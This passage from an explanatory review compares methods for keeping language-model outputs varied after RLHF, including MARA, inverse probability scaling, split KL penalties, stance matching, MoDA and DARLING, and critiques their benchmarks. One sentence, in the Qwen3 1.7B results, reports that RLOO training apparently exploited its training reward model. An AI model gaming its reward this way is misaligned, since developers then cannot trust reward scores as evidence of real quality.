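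MARA also ignores differences in reward above the threshold, which can be a drawback. The table shows the optimum for three pairs of rewards, assuming both responses pass the threshold. It includes inverse probability scaling, an alternative from Sinha and colleagues, without a KL penalty.

| Rewards of A and B | Ordinary optimum, A / B | MARA, A / B | Inverse probability scaling, A / B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
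| 1.0 and 1.0 | 95% / 5% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| 1.0 and 0.8 | 99.3% / 0.7% | 50% / 50% | 56% / 44% |
| 0.8 and 1.0 | 72% / 28% | 50% / 50% | 44% / 56% |

In the second row, MARA lowers the average reward from almost 1.0 to 0.9. In the third row, it raises the average from 0.86 to 0.9, because the ordinary penalty was keeping the probability of the better response down. Among good responses, the loss in reward is at most the gap between the threshold and the highest reward, so a developer can limit it by setting a high threshold.

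Inverse probability scaling divides each outcome's reward by how often it appears in the current batch. This cancels the advantage that common outcomes gain by being sampled more often, so each outcome's share of samples ends up proportional to its reward. Sinha and colleagues tested the method on puzzles with a known set of valid solutions. When the task was to rebuild three-dimensional shapes from a view from above, repeated sampling recovered 90 per cent of the solutions after training with this method, compared with 32 per cent after training with GRPO. On puzzles about logical rules, the figures were 61 and 9.5 per cent.

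Proportional shares suit these puzzles better than they suit conversation. Adding ten to every reward changes nothing in the Bradley–Terry model, but it would turn the 56/44 split in the table into an almost even one. Mediocre responses can also receive most of the probability when there are many of them. If three responses have a reward of 1 and a hundred have a reward of 0.2, the hundred together receive 87 per cent of the probability.

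The method also needs a way to identify when two responses are the same outcome. If eight stories had the same plot but different wording, each would still have a frequency of one eighth, so the scaling would not favour any of them. Batch size matters even on the puzzles. In the task about cause and effect, Sinha and colleagues' headline result of 44 per cent came from the best of 15 combinations of settings. With only four samples per batch, the method recovered 18 per cent, barely more than GRPO's 16 per cent.

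MARA has a related problem because its formula equalises the probabilities of exact texts. If one joke has fifty good wordings and another has five, a policy that gives each wording the same probability produces the first joke ten times as often.

GX-Chen and colleagues' own results show both the promise and the difficulty. On the task of picking 1 or 2, where ordinary training nearly always collapsed to one number, many runs with MARA learned to give the two about equally often. They also tried MARA in the Qwen3 1.7B experiment described earlier:

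| Training | Training reward | Reward from a second model | Lexical diversity (EAD) | Embedding distance | Different ideas out of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.9 | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 15.6 | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.4 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.3 | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA's training reward was only slightly lower than RLOO's, and a reward model not used in training scored MARA's responses higher. This suggests that RLOO's advantage came partly from exploiting the training reward. The diversity results were mixed, although the researchers' project page describes better diversity with no loss of quality, "exactly as the theory predicts". With both versions of MARA, lexical diversity rose but embedding distance stayed below the starting model's. The number of different ideas rose clearly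 only with the forward penalty. With the reverse penalty, the gain over the starting model was about half the standard error of either score.

Both methods have also improved the search for new drug molecules with chemical language models, where variety is useful. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the two papers report very different results for the same baseline, the REINVENT algorithm. On a task with the same name and reward threshold, GX-Chen and colleagues report that REINVENT found 100 good molecules after about 1,400 evaluations, while Sinha and colleagues report that it found about one molecule in 5,000. The experiments must have differed in some important way, so the much larger improvement from inverse probability scaling on that task may be weak evidence of how well the method works.

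### Splitting the penalty in two

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty itself and split it into parts. The KL divergence is a cross-entropy minus an entropy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \underbrace{-\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}_{\text{cross-entropy}} \;-\; \underbrace{\Big(-\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y)\Big)}_{\text{entropy}}$$

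The cross-entropy is low when the policy writes text that the reference policy finds likely. The entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. Ordinary RLHF gives both the same weight, β, so a developer who wants more spread must also accept a stronger pull towards the reference. With a separate weight $\beta_H$ for the entropy and $\beta_C$ for the cross-entropy, the optimum becomes

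$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta_C/\beta_H}\, e^{r(y)/\beta_H}$$

When the cross-entropy and entropy weights are equal, this is the usual RLHF formula. In the earlier coffee-and-tea example, ordinary RLHF at β = 0.1 suggested coffee 98.3 per cent of the time. Keeping the cross-entropy weight at 0.1 and raising the entropy weight to 0.2 lowers this to 88 per cent. An entropy weight of 1 lowers it to 60 per cent, which matches the vote.

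By the same formula, if the entropy weight is $T$ times the cross-entropy weight, the new optimum is the ordinary one at β = $\beta_C$ with every whole response's probability raised to the power 1/$T$ and rescaled. This amounts to applying a temperature to complete responses. It has an advantage over raising the temperature of each token, because the policy learns to spread probability over responses whose final reward is high. But it also weakens the reference policy's preference for fluent text over nonsense, so the policy relies more on the reward model to penalise nonsense, which the reward model has seen few examples of.

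MARA applies the same idea selectively. For responses above the threshold, its bonus cancels the cross-entropy part of the penalty and leaves only the entropy part. The penalty still pulls responses below the threshold toward the reference policy.

Other researchers would replace the KL divergence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has neglected other f-divergences as a way to stop models trained on verifiable rewards from losing accuracy over repeated attempts. According to Lanchantin and colleagues, *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) tested other divergences with DPO and found that the forward divergence gave the best diversity but lowered accuracy. Changing the divergence may therefore shift the balance between reward and diversity without removing the trade-off.

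### Fixing how often each perspective appears

All these methods leave the final mix of responses to follow from the rewards and the sampling. Dierking and colleagues, whose experiments showed models losing the ability to take the other side, propose that developers state the mix they want. A target $q$ gives the desired share of each perspective, and the objective gains a second penalty, with weight λ, for departing from it:

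$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{\pi}\,\|\,q)$$

Here $p^{\pi}$ is the share of each perspective in the policy's responses. Dierking and colleagues prove that the new penalty changes only these shares. Within a perspective, the relative probabilities of the responses stay as ordinary RLHF would have left them, so the best argument for each side remains the most likely one. The shares themselves settle at

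$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-w}\, q(s)^{w}, \qquad w = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\beta}$$

If the target for drinks is 60 per cent coffee and β is 0.1, setting λ to 0.1 reduces coffee's share from 98.3 to about 90 per cent, and setting λ to 0.9 reduces it to 68 per cent. Matching the target exactly would lower average reward by about 0.16 units, because the policy would suggest the slightly less popular drink much more often. As β approaches zero, the penalty guarantees that every perspective in the target keeps some probability, but a large gap in reward can still make that probability very small.

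The practical version, stance-distribution matching, also uses language models to judge whether a prompt raises the issue in question and to place each response on a scale between two opposing positions. Because estimating the shares for every prompt would require many samples, the method pools the ratings from all relevant prompts. A model could therefore meet the target by always recommending a detailed plan for some trips and always recommending an open one for others. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target more natural for deployed models, but it doesn't require responses to any single prompt to become more diverse.

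The evaluation is preliminary. In two settings, researchers rewarded a Llama 3 8B model for favouring one side of one cultural value and set a target mix for a different value. The rewarded side came to dominate, and the mix on the other value moved closer to its target. This shows that the two aims can coexist when they concern different values, but it doesn't test the harder case, where the reward favours one side of the same disagreement the developer wants to keep balanced. The question of who should choose the target also remains open.

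### Training separate modes

Varied answers are unhelpful when a user asks for a fact such as Einstein's birthday. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, a method intended to let one model give either varied or consistent answers. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, once under each instruction from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". Each response earns a diversity reward based on its distance from the nearest of the other five, measured with sentence embeddings, but only if its quality score passes a threshold based on five responses from the original model. Training also penalises excessive length, the wrong language and mentions of the role.

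The trained model gives varied responses when it has the role instructions and is supposed to behave normally without them. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained version of Qwen3 8B named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original. The trained model's responses were 77 per cent more diverse, by embedding distance, than those of the untrained model given the same numbered roles. Training on the diversity reward alone produced the most variety but ruined accuracy when the model used its roles.

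General ability reportedly improved, with average accuracy on seven benchmarks rising from 62.9 to 73.2 per cent. Part of that rise may have little to do with diversity. With another starting model, GLM-4 9B, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 21.8 to 84.9 per cent after training on 10,000 mostly general prompts. A jump that large probably means the original model often failed to give its answers in the expected format.

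The loss of quality is clearer on open-ended tasks. For the version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering, the NoveltyBench quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39 as embedding distance, a measure of diversity, tripled. When the task was to propose future research papers based on earlier ones, the version without reasoning gained almost no variety and lost some quality.

### Measures the training did not target

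A method that rewards embedding distance should increase embedding distance, so the more useful evidence comes from other measures. *Forty Shades of Blue* includes one, a classifier that estimates whether two responses say different things. It learned from labels produced by an NLI model. These are the averages over four open-ended tasks, before and after MoDA:

| Starting model | Embedding distance | Separate classifier |
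| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 0.16 → 0.42 | 0.43 → 0.48 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 0.17 → 0.70 | 0.44 → 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 → 0.39 | 0.46 → 0.46 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.33 → 0.50 | 0.46 → 0.48 |

The two scales aren't equivalent, since the classifier's scores stay within a fairly narrow range for every model. Even so, Llama's average classifier score didn't change. On one task, proposing hypotheses to explain a dataset, its embedding distance rose from 0.21 to 0.32 while its classifier score fell from 0.47 to 0.41.

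Very high embedding distances are also suspect, because good answers to the same question should have something in common. The reasoning version of Qwen3 reached 0.91 on a set of open-ended chat prompts, whereas Kirk and colleagues' summaries of different Reddit posts had a distance of about 0.73, although with a different embedding model. The paper that reports the 0.91 score pairs diversity with accuracy on benchmarks such as school mathematics, so its results don't show whether the varied chat responses were any good.

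DARLING has a similar weakness, because its classifier was trained on the same human annotations as NoveltyBench's scoring classifier. DARLING's results on a creative-writing benchmark are more independent, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the stories. The 8-billion-parameter model's rating rose from 636 to 905 with DARLING and to 659 with GRPO. The DARLING-trained model did best on originality and avoiding clichés.

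*Forty Shades of Blue* reports smaller gains from applying DARLING's original recipe to Qwen3 8B. Embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.23, the separate classifier's score barely changed, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 82 to 55 per cent. DivPO did better than DARLING in this comparison, but Li and colleagues found the reverse. In both papers, the authors' new method came first. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so the rankings need confirmation from researchers without a competing method.

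Stories can also stay alike in ways that these scores don't measure. A 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning found that story openings and emotional arcs still collapse under diversity-preserving training. Counting different words wouldn't reveal this, because sixteen stories could have different characters, settings and vocabulary yet all begin with the weather and move from grief to quiet hope. A shared structure may also barely affect embedding distance.

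The published samples from MoDA include a smaller example. When asked for a well-received book, the original Qwen3 named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The trained model's six roles named *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Night Tiger*, *The Midnight Library* and *The Great Gatsby*. This list would get the maximum score on any count of distinct answers because all six titles are different, even though four contain "night".

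### Equal coverage and resemblance to the base model

Even a method that raised reward without losing diversity might move a model further from its base. In the example with two correct responses, ordinary RL at its optimum keeps the reference policy's 95/5 split, so its KL divergence from that policy is zero. MARA's even split has a divergence of 0.83 nats. If the reference were the base model, MARA would therefore produce a more diverse policy than ordinary RL, but one less faithful to the base.

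Whether rare good answers should appear as often as common ones depends on the purpose. Equal frequency helps someone looking for ideas, but someone simulating a population needs the common answers to stay common. Spreading probability evenly over responses that receive high reward also does not restore the base model's range of styles. If the reward model gives higher scores to polished assistant prose, the policy would produce many ideas in the same style.

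Most of these experiments also start from instruction-tuned models, so a model that ends up more diverse than it started may still not have recovered the base model's diversity. DARLING and MARA can reward only what the policy samples during training. If earlier training stages have reduced a kind of story to one in 10,000 responses, a batch of eight will almost never contain one to reward.
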